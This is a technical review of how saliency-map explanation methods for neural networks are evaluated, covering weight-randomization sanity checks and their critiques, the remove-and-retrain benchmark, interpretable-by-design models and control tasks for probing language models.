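In their full paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported signed and absolute comparisons side by side, but they kept their warning that the pictures can mislead. Sundararajan and Taly largely agree, writing that people look at pictures rather than numbers and that a careless picture can lose information. Even their own signed pictures hide the size of the scores by stretching every map to the same brightness range, so a viewer can't see that a randomized network's scores add up to almost zero.

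In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map regardless of the model's weights. They add that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

The objection therefore defends integrated gradients only for users who look at the signs of the attributions, and it does not help guided backpropagation, which also failed the signed comparison. It also does not show that integrated gradients is trustworthy. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the experiment had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

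### Pictures with a single object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticized the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network that preserves the input well may produce a map that highlights it too. The two maps then look alike even if the saliency method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect on ImageNet, where the object that matches the label often appears alone in the centre of the photograph.

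They express this argument as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The saliency map depends on the image and the model, so each has an arrow to the map. The task, meaning the joint distribution of images and labels, has an arrow to the model, which learns from it, and another to the image, because the test images come from the same task. Besides the direct arrow from model to map, a second path therefore runs from the model back to the task, then to the image and on to the map. Statisticians call this a back-door path, and it can distort an estimate of the model's effect on the map unless one holds the task fixed.

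Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the trained and random networks separately for each task $t$ and average over the tasks from which the image $x$ could have come:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. If ordinary digit recognition is the only task, the formula reduces to the 2018 test. But the same digit image could also be used in other tasks, and a method that looks insensitive on one task may be sensitive on another.

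This problem is better described as selection than as confounding, because testing on a few similar tasks can make a method look less sensitive than it would be on other tasks. The 2018 test already blocks the back-door path by comparing two maps of the same image.

To show this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks on which a trained network's saliency map should differ from a random network's. For the simplest, they took about half the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones, which it did perfectly. On intact digits, the trained network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network.

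In another task, each digit had a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to it. One network was trained to recognize the addition and a second to recognize the digit, and both reached 99 percent test accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

They also paired small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was the class of the photograph from the espresso group, whichever side it was on. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to a test accuracy of about 0.77. In their example, its maps marked only the espresso, while maps from a random ResNet-18 and from a pretrained one without fine-tuning marked both photographs. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed the randomization test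 on all these tasks.

The experiments refute the claim that training has no effect on guided backpropagation maps, although the evidence consists of example maps rather than similarity scores. They do not address the method's main fault, because they leave open whether the maps depend on the layers that finally choose the class. The networks compared differ in their lower layers as well as their upper ones, and Nie and colleagues had already found that the lower layers shape the guided backpropagation map. A network that learns to disregard rectangles may filter them out in its early layers, and its map would then differ.

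Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must depend on a model to be suitable for debugging it, but they object that this requirement may be too weak to be useful. If the gradient and guided backpropagation both meet it on a suitable task, it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### The clash with occlusion tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues started from a contradiction between randomization tests and occlusion tests, which hide the highest-ranked parts of an image and measure how much the prediction falls. In each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches one by one with the same patches from a blurred copy. Blurring removes texture but roughly preserves colour, so the altered images are less unnatural than images with black or random patches.

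They ran this test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the randomization test, guided backpropagation and LRP did poorly and the other three methods did well. A researcher who relied on only one of the tests would thus discard the methods that do well on the other.

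Binder and colleagues treat occlusion as an imperfect standard, since its results depend on how one alters the image. But occlusion tests the trained network that people will use, whereas a network with random upper layers is unlike any that people would deploy. They therefore looked for the cause of the contradiction in the randomization test, and found one problem in how it measures similarity and another in the randomization itself.

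### Noise gets a nearly perfect score

Many randomization tests use the structural similarity index (SSIM), for which a lower value means a better result. For two maps $A$ and $B$, or two patches of them, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = m \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ stands for a variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ for the covariance between the maps. $C_2$ is a small constant that depends on the range of the scores. The factor $m$ compares the means of the two maps. It equals 1 if they are the same and can't exceed 1. Binder and colleagues proved that, for fixed means and variances and a covariance that isn't negative, the SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Its value is then at most

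$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

For scores between 0 and 1, a common choice is $C_2 = 0.0009$. If both maps have a variance of 0.05, the bound is $0.0009 / 0.1009$, or about 0.009. Two independent noise images therefore get an almost perfect result, although neither explains anything.

Adding noise also improves the test result of a method that does produce a picture. Suppose a method returns the same map, with a variance of 0.05, before and after randomization. The SSIM is 1, the worst possible result. Now add independent noise with mean zero and a variance of 0.05 to each copy. The variances double to 0.1 while the covariance stays at 0.05, so the SSIM falls to $0.1009 / 0.2009$, or about 0.5, even though the method depends on the weights no more than before.

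Binder and colleagues proved that uncorrelated maps also get the best possible result on Spearman rank correlation and on the mean squared difference between normalized maps, again among maps whose covariance isn't negative. For maps with means near zero, the squared difference is at most about 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, an effect called gradient shattering. Binder and colleagues suspect that this effect explains part of these methods' good results.

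This objection casts much more doubt on a pass than on a failure. Independent noise lowers the similarity between two maps, so it can help a bad method pass, but it can't make two maps almost identical.

### What randomizing the upper layers leaves in place

The other problem arises because the 2018 cascade starts at the output, so some of the lower layers keep their trained weights until it reaches the bottom. Such a network is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the randomized upper ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither can the output, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score near zero before and after the randomization, which makes the maps more similar.

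Binder and colleagues show the effect on VGG-16 by randomizing the layers above the twelfth with five different random seeds. Both before and after randomization, the LRP maps highlighted features such as the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, and gave little weight to the grass and the surface of a lake.

Strong activations tend to keep their influence too. Suppose that a unit with random weights receives two groups of positive inputs, and that every input in the strong group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group makes a positive contribution to the unit, the probability that the weak group makes a larger one is at most

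$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of weak inputs}}{\text{number of strong inputs}}}.$$

For $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, this is about 3 percent. If there are nine times as many weak inputs as strong ones, it is about 9 percent. Regions with strong activations will therefore usually dominate a map even when the layers above them are random. The theorem applies to a single unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples to extend it to whole networks.

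Skip connections preserve even more. In a ResNet block, a skip connection carries an unchanged copy of the input past the layers and adds it to their output. Randomizing one of those layers leaves the copy intact. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of ResNet-34, the new scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes correlated clearly with the old ones. The network was still doing much the same thing, so a faithful explanation should also have stayed similar. In the LRP maps, only the part of the explanation that passed through the randomized layer changed much.

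The argument about skip connections is stronger when researchers randomize one layer at a time than when they use the cascade, which destroys the class scores in its first step. The other arguments explain why faithful maps may stay somewhat similar, but not why they should be almost identical. A map can leave out the lake in both networks and still mark the fish differently. Sixt and colleagues also found that the affected methods give nearly the same map for two different classes on a trained, unrandomized network, so damage to the network can't be the cause of that similarity.

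In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu dispute the role of strong activations. They traced guided backpropagation and two similar methods back from the largest 10 percent of the activations in a layer of VGG-16, and separately from the smallest 10 percent of the non-zero ones. The two sets of maps differed when traced from lower layers but were the same when traced from higher layers, so large activations can't be what keeps the maps stable.

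Zheng and colleagues prefer the explanation that these methods discard negative signals during the backward pass, and that what is left points more and more in the direction of the image. Random weights have the same effect as long as they favour no direction, so randomization hardly changes the map. To check this, they removed most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them. In a fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25 percent of the inputs. The maps then lost much of their content, so the methods do depend on the upper weights in some way that randomization doesn't reveal.

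The same theory explains why the maps do well in occlusion tests. They highlight pixels that activate many units, and hiding those pixels disrupts the prediction. But this success is weak evidence that a map explains a particular class. If a photograph shows only one object, hiding its most conspicuous parts will lower the model's score for that object's class, even if the map would have been the same for every other class.

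### A smoothed and an efficient version

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two repairs in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Two of these researchers had also worked with Binder. One repair, a smooth version of the test, reduces noise in the maps. It computes a map for each of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and averages the maps, does the same on the randomized network, and compares the two averages.

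Averaging raised the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad considerably but hardly affected guided backpropagation, as one would expect if noise had favoured the gradient-based methods. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless averaging 50 copies leaves most of the noise in place, noise explains only a small part of the differences that Adebayo and colleagues found. Hedström and colleagues also concede that noisiness is arguably a property of the method, so removing it could make a method look better or worse than it will be in use.

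Their efficient version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, a measure of how widely the scores are spread:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy between the map $e$ from the trained network and the map $\hat{e}$ from a fully randomized one:

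$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

If 90 percent of the pixels are in one bin and 10 percent in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and $q$ is about 3.3. The idea is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. *REPEAT* (2024) adopts the test because it needs only two maps per image.

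However, a histogram does not record where the pixels are. If randomization moved the highlight from the bird to the branch without changing the histogram, $q$ would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely. If it left the highlight on the bird and added some noise, $q$ could be positive. The number is also easy to misread. *REPEAT* treats a high value as desirable, in line with the original definition. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of remote-sensing images, gives the same formula but takes low values as a sign that the explanations are uncorrelated, although the formula does not measure correlation.

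Hedström and colleagues also followed a suggestion by Binder and colleagues and randomized from the bottom up, so that the trained features disappear first. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy fell to chance after the first randomized layer in either order. But every method's maps changed more in the bottom-up order, including those of guided backpropagation and an LRP rule that had seemed almost unaffected in the top-down order. Bottom-up randomization is a fairer test of whether a map depends on the network at all, but it is less able to detect the particular fault of guided backpropagation, because randomizing the lower layers changes the map whether or not it depends on the upper ones.

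Hedström and colleagues tested whether the repairs were more reliable than the original by making small and large changes to images and weights. A good measure should respond only to the large changes. They combined the outcomes into a score from 0 to 1. In each of 16 combinations of data, network and methods, at least one of the two new versions scored higher than the original test, though often by less than the margin of error. The efficient version scored between 0.55 and 0.74 and the original between 0.52 and 0.69, so neither is close to perfectly reliable.

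Both repairs still destroy much or all of the network. Gupta and Arora had asked for subtler and less disruptive checks in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). Sixt and colleagues used one such check, starting the backward pass from a random vector at a chosen layer. This leaves the weights unchanged, so researchers can see whether a map depends on the signal from later layers without having to explain an implausible network. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists this check in its review of evaluation methods.

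### What the test can settle

A clear failure on the randomization test is enough to rule a method out for some purposes. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces several attribution methods and tests them by randomizing the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16. One method, SplitLRP, gave almost the same maps before and after randomization, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Noise can't explain such a high value, and shared irrelevant pixels are unlikely to account for all of it. SplitLRP is therefore unsuitable for finding faults in those layers, though it may still be useful for studying the layers below.

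The test can't show which of two passing methods is better. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use it only to decide whether randomization changes the explanation. By that standard, all ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested passed, because all their maps changed to some degree. When Hedström and colleagues ranked the methods, the order differed considerably between the original test and the efficient version, which placed guided backpropagation above the gradient. They also included a method that assigns random numbers to the pixels. It should have come last every time, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP ranked below it by a small margin.

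Researchers still read the results as rankings. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a supplementary check. Yet it interprets the very low similarities of two other new methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, as proof of exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights. Noisier maps could have produced the same numbers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the same criticism but keeps the rank correlation of absolute scores, although Binder and colleagues had proved that noise lowers this measure too. The paper also assigns zero similarity to any map that is constant over the whole image. LIME and KernelSHAP get this value on a fully randomized ResNet-50, whose output no longer depends on the parts of the image that they vary. A constant map is the right answer for such a network, but noise would also score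 close to zero.

A similarity score is easier to interpret next to a baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a weather model, randomizes all the weights at once with five different seeds. It compares the trained model's maps with those of the random models, and the random models' maps with one another. The second comparison shows how much similarity comes from the input and the architecture alone. In Sundararajan and Taly's MNIST experiment, multiplying random vectors by the same images gave a correlation of 0.42, so the correlation of 0.4 between trained and random networks may not indicate a partial failure.

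## What explainability researchers changed after 2018

Papers proposing new saliency methods soon routinely included the randomization test, often in a weaker form than the original. In their 2024 review, Wang and colleagues list it among the standard evaluations, along with human ratings, tests that remove pixels, and localization tests, which check whether a map marks the labelled object. They also use the 2018 findings to criticize localization tests. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow in the background, guided backpropagation still outlines the dog. The map then passes the localization test without showing that the snow caused the mistake.

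### From a minimum requirement to a certificate

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, by Gupta and Arora, computes a gradient-times-input map for every class, not just the predicted one. In a ReLU network without added constants, the pixel scores for a class add up to the class score, so the method treats each pixel's score as its contribution to that class. The final map keeps a pixel's positive score for the predicted class only if the pixel has no higher score for another class, and a negative score only if it has no lower one. All other pixels are set to zero. For example, if a pixel of a handwritten 3 contributes 0.5 to the score for "3" but 0.8 to the score for "7", it disappears from the map.

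This competition almost guarantees that a map will pass the randomization test. When the output weights are random, each of the $k$ classes is equally likely to give a pixel its highest or its lowest score, so the map for the predicted class keeps only about $2/k$ of the pixels, or 0.2 percent for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. (Gupta and Arora give $1/k$, which counts only the positive scores.) Gupta and Arora's maps for VGG-19 went almost blank as soon as they randomized the output layer, while the bird stayed visible in the ordinary gradient times input maps.

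By the same reasoning, competition would also blank out guided backpropagation maps on such a network, because tiny differences between the classes would decide which pixels remain. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that competition keeps the right pixels on a trained network. To support that claim, Gupta and Arora rely on a simplified model with random vectors and on example maps, which they judged about as good as those of gradient times input.

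Other papers used the test as a brief final check. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) introduced a method that divides an image into quadrants, measures how much each contributes to the prediction, and subdivides only the relevant ones. In an appendix, the researchers randomized all the weights of a small network that detects crosses in artificial pictures. They judged the maps by eye and found that their method and all five competitors, including Grad-CAM, passed. But randomizing all the layers at once can't reveal that a map ignores only the upper ones, which was the main fault of guided backpropagation. The paper does not report the test for the larger networks the researchers had trained on blood smears and street scenes.

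Some researchers treated passing the test as proof that a method was reliable, which Adebayo and colleagues had never claimed. *SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes the test as a way to validate whether a method is a reliable explanation, and reports a pass on the basis of one example image. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, found that the correlation between their maps before and after randomization fell below 0.5. They took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", although maps of pure noise would have given an even lower correlation.

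Researchers also began using the word "sanity" for other tests. *CAMERAS* (2021), which calls its method "sanity preserving" in its subtitle, compares saliency maps to adversarial perturbations, tiny pixel changes chosen to alter the prediction as much as possible.

### Object detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues extended the test to networks that locate objects as well as name them. They applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each to three detectors, and rated the maps for 15 photographs on six visual criteria, such as whether the texture changed after randomization. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of integrated gradients scored 5. Padmanabhan and colleagues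 concluded that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method, and that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable of the three.

Their own observations suggest a simpler explanation for part of this result. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and reduces to the plain gradient, which had passed the 2018 sanity checks. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that persisted after randomization and kept the structural similarity high. These effects come from how the method interacts with each architecture, and they don't show that one detector is easier to understand than another.

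The study also shows how loosely researchers can define a pass. Padmanabhan and colleagues counted a method as passing if it met any one of the six criteria. They accordingly report that all the methods passed, but elsewhere they say that Faster R-CNN failed. In the conclusion, they write that only EfficientDet-D0 passed both the weight test and the label test, although they ran the label test only on SSD.

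### Remove and retrain

A test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", addresses the known weakness of deletion tests, which can't tell the loss of important pixels from the effect of unfamiliar, damaged images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two by training a new network on the damaged images:

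1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image, and rank the pixels by score.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger loss of accuracy means a better ranking.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" trained ResNet-50 five times for each method and each fraction of pixels removed, on each of three collections of photographs. As controls, it ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the trained network.

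The random control shows why retraining matters. ResNet-50 labelled 76.7 percent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to about 0.5 percent, but a retrained network reached 63.5 percent. The remaining pixels still held enough information to identify most of the objects, so most of the original network's failure came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

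The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking, and SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient. Only two variants clearly beat the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared squares SmoothGrad's noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which Adebayo and colleagues had introduced, takes the variance of those gradients.

This ranking differs from the results of the randomization test, which the plain gradient had passed. It also fits poorly with simple cases such as the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, where the gradient is the same everywhere, so its variance is zero and VarGrad gives both inputs a score of zero.

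One reason for such discrepancies is that ROAR measures how much information about the label the removed pixels carried, which isn't always how much the original network relied on them. An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR illustrates this. It has 16 features, of which only the first four carry the signal $z$ that determines the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}.$$

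The vector $a$ is zero outside the first four features, $\eta$ is noise that all 16 features share in proportions given by $d$, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. Hooker and colleagues removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, starting with the twelve that carry no signal. A retrained linear model lost no accuracy until they began removing the four informative features, while the original model's accuracy fell quickly. They count this as a success for ROAR. But the original model uses the other twelve features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so a faithful explanation of that model should give them some weight.

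Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, the inputs may have been useless, or the remaining pixels may have carried the same information.

### Better scores from blurred maps

Researchers adopted ROAR widely despite the computation it requires. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs each. This takes 120 training runs, so the paper reports the test only for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applies ROAR to brain recordings from people with and without autism and keeps random rankings as a baseline.

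*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) contains an early sign of a problem with ROAR. Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's new method. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps, and the gap closed when they smoothed their own.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, turned this suspicion into a general objection. Let $A$ be the map for an image $X$, and let $Z$ stand for the network and the saliency method that produced it. If someone blurs the map without looking at anything else, the blurred map $\tilde{A}$ can't carry more information about $Z$ than the original did:

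$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Blurring can nevertheless improve the ROAR score.

Song and colleagues prove that this kind of mismatch is possible, using two-pixel images in which the label always equals the first pixel. In their example, a saliency method ranks the first pixel higher for half of the networks and the second pixel higher for the other half, so removing the top-ranked pixel destroys the label information only half the time. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, the new map reveals nothing about the network, yet it gets the best possible ROAR score because its top-ranked pixel always determines the label.

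Their experiments show the same effect on photographs. They compared accuracy before and after blurring for three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant of the test. Even for the random baseline, accuracy depends on the shape of the removed area. On a collection of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy when half the pixels were missing at random, but only 28 percent when the missing half formed a single rectangle. A network can partly fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

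Popular methods do no better than chance partly because their maps are scattered and noisy, so the result doesn't show that the original network ignored the pixels they highlight.

Software has made it easier to run several such tests together. Padmanabhan and colleagues point to Quantus, a toolkit by Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) with measures of faithfulness, robustness and other properties. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues (2020), who applied sanity checks to the evaluation measures themselves and found measures of faithfulness unreliable. Running several measures with a toolkit doesn't show which one to trust when they disagree. Researchers also still use the tests that take less computation because they don't require retraining. Xuan and colleagues and Jeanneret and colleagues both use them, in part with blurred images.

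### Concepts and interpretable models

Some researchers drew a more radical conclusion and stopped trying to explain ordinary networks after training. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation simpler than the model can't be perfectly faithful, a point Jacovi and Goldberg also made a year later. In her view, a saliency map shows at most which parts of an image a network uses, not how it uses them. In her example, a photograph of a dog has nearly the same map for the label "husky" as for the label "flute". She also denied that interpretable models must be less accurate.

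Researchers have designed several models to make the reasons for a prediction part of the computation. Concept bottleneck models first predict properties people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those properties alone. ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped develop, compares parts of an image with typical examples learned during training.

Jeanneret and colleagues built a transformer, the Hindered Transformer or HiT, that produces its saliency map as part of its prediction. An ordinary vision transformer divides an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, so nobody can easily trace the result back to one patch. HiT processes each patch separately and lets the patches meet only in a running total that determines the class. If $u_{l,v}$ is what patch $v$ adds to the total in layer $l$, and $w_c$ contains the output weights for class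 $c$, then, apart from constants,

$$S_c = \sum_{v} \Big( \sum_{l} w_c \cdot u_{l,v} \Big).$$

The term in brackets is the score of patch $v$ on the map. These scores add up exactly to the class score, and computing them requires no separate explanation method.

Jeanneret and colleagues used this design to compare Grad-CAM with a known decomposition. They started from an empty image, restored the highest-ranked regions first, and tracked the predicted probability. On ImageNet, HiT's own maps scored 0.57 and Grad-CAM maps of the same network scored 0.49, where higher is better. They concluded that methods like Grad-CAM do not consistently find the regions a network uses.

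Contributions that sum exactly are still an incomplete explanation. The weight HiT gives a patch depends on the other patches, so removing one can change the contributions of the rest. Jeanneret and colleagues also concede that their maps show where the network found its evidence but not which features it used. Rudin saw much the same limit in ordinary saliency maps.

Interpretability also reduced accuracy. The larger version of HiT labelled 75.0 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.1 and 83.6 percent for two ordinary transformers. ProtoPFormer, a transformer that uses prototypes, avoided this loss on a collection of bird photographs, where it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary transformers of its size. According to Jeanneret and colleagues, however, its design doesn't guarantee that each part of its map reflects only that part of the image.

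Researchers who kept using attribution reply that people need explanations of networks that already exist. Wang and colleagues note that computing gradients takes only one backward pass and requires no change to the model. Teneggi and colleagues want to find out what an accurate medical classifier has learned, in case it has discovered signs of disease that doctors don't know. Replacing it with a more transparent classifier would not tell them that. Gupta and Arora likewise presented their competition step as a way to keep existing methods useful. These are reasons to want attribution, but they don't show that any particular map is faithful.

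### What stayed in use

Researchers kept using guided backpropagation after it failed the 2018 tests. The 2021 paper on fine-grained explanations still includes it as a baseline and reports that a retrained network loses no accuracy until 70 percent of the pixels are removed. Padmanabhan and colleagues chose it as one of their two main methods, even though they report that it had failed both 2018 tests on classifiers. Wang and colleagues describe it in their catalogue and note the failure in a later chapter, where they repeat the overstated claim that it is independent of the model's parameters.

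Grad-CAM is still a common baseline, used by Xuan and colleagues in 2023 and Jeanneret and colleagues in 2025. Wang and colleagues review the many refinements of integrated gradients, which had a mixed result in 2018, and *GNN-VIEW* applied the method to a weather model in 2026. Individual papers like these show that a method is still in use, but only yearly counts of papers that use it could show whether the 2018 results made it less popular.

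When a later study omits a method, it is hard to tell whether "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" was the reason. Xuan and colleagues leave guided backpropagation out of their comparison because they include only methods that give different maps for different classes. Selvaraju and colleagues had already criticized guided backpropagation for failing to do this in 2016.

The 2018 paper's influence is clearest where researchers cite it and run its tests. Studies of fragility, which showed that tiny changes to an image can greatly change its saliency map, influenced researchers in other ways. Wang and colleagues treat fragility as a security problem, since an attacker could discredit an explanation without changing the prediction. Xuan and colleagues cite Ghorbani, Abid and Zou as a reason to avoid gradients when building a map, and use Adebayo and colleagues' tests only to evaluate the finished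 method.

The causes of the other changes are less certain. ROAR appeared in June 2018, four months before the full paper by Adebayo and colleagues, so it can't be a response to that paper. The two papers share an author, Been Kim, who proposed a way to explain networks through human concepts in 2017 and later helped develop concept bottleneck models. Jeanneret and colleagues justify their interpretable design by citing the needs of high-stakes applications and doubts about whether attention maps explain decisions. They mention the randomization test only when evaluating the result.

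## Random-network controls for probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who used probes to study language networks faced the same problem at about the same time as Adebayo and colleagues. They had to work out whether a probe's accuracy reflected what a network had learned or what any network would pass on from its input.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, appeared a month before the full saliency paper. Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. As Hewitt and Liang (2019) recount in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, the probes were almost as accurate on untrained networks as on trained ones. They were clearly more accurate on the trained networks only when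 they had fewer training examples. Zhang and Bowman also had probes identify nearby words, and these probes were most accurate on the untrained networks. They concluded that the trained networks' advantage on parts of speech came from having learned about language, not from retaining words better.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, made a similar comparison for whole sentences. They used random weights to combine pretrained word vectors, so only the combining step was random. They found that trained sentence encoders did better by "surprisingly little".

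### Control tasks and selectivity

Like the network, the probe learns from examples. With enough flexibility and enough examples, it can learn the task by itself from activations that do little more than identify each word.

Hewitt and Liang measured this with what they called a control task. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used it as the word's label wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two accuracies:

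$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. The table shows percentages for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
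| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger of the two hidden-layer probes scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the control task. Its small advantage on the real task could therefore be due to its capacity. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent, compared with 93.0 percent on the matching control task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

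Hewitt and Liang then applied their probes to an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe identified the part of speech correctly 96.3 percent of the time on this network and 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer. Although these accuracies are nearly equal, the probe did much better on the control task with the untrained network, at 75.7 percent compared with 65.2. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so a probe there must use something ELMo has learned from context. A word's identity often reveals its part of speech, but not which other word it depends on. On grammatical dependencies, accuracy alone showed an advantage for the trained network, where a simple probe reached 89.7 and 84.5 percent on the two layers, compared with 79.9 percent on the untrained network.

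The control task resembles the label randomization test, except that it trains only the probe on random labels and leaves the network unchanged. Hewitt and Liang do not cite the saliency paper. They built on earlier language research that used random networks, and on experiments in which neural networks memorized random labels.

Other researchers accepted the need for such a baseline but criticized its design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but would have only one tag in the control task. The best solution to such a task is pure memorization, so the task is a poor imitation of a real linguistic problem.

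*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its new method, which reads out a property by prompting the language model itself, scored 74.5 percent on a control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The conflict arises because selectivity treats control-task accuracy as a property of the probe alone. That accuracy also depends on the activations, which carry the word identities that determine the random labels. Hewitt and Liang's earlier figures show this dependence. The same kind of linear probe scored 75.7 percent on the control task with the untrained network, and 71.2 and 65.2 percent with ELMo's two layers.

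*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations. This measure reflects both the probe's final accuracy and how hard the task is to learn, and researchers do not need to tune the probe for selectivity.

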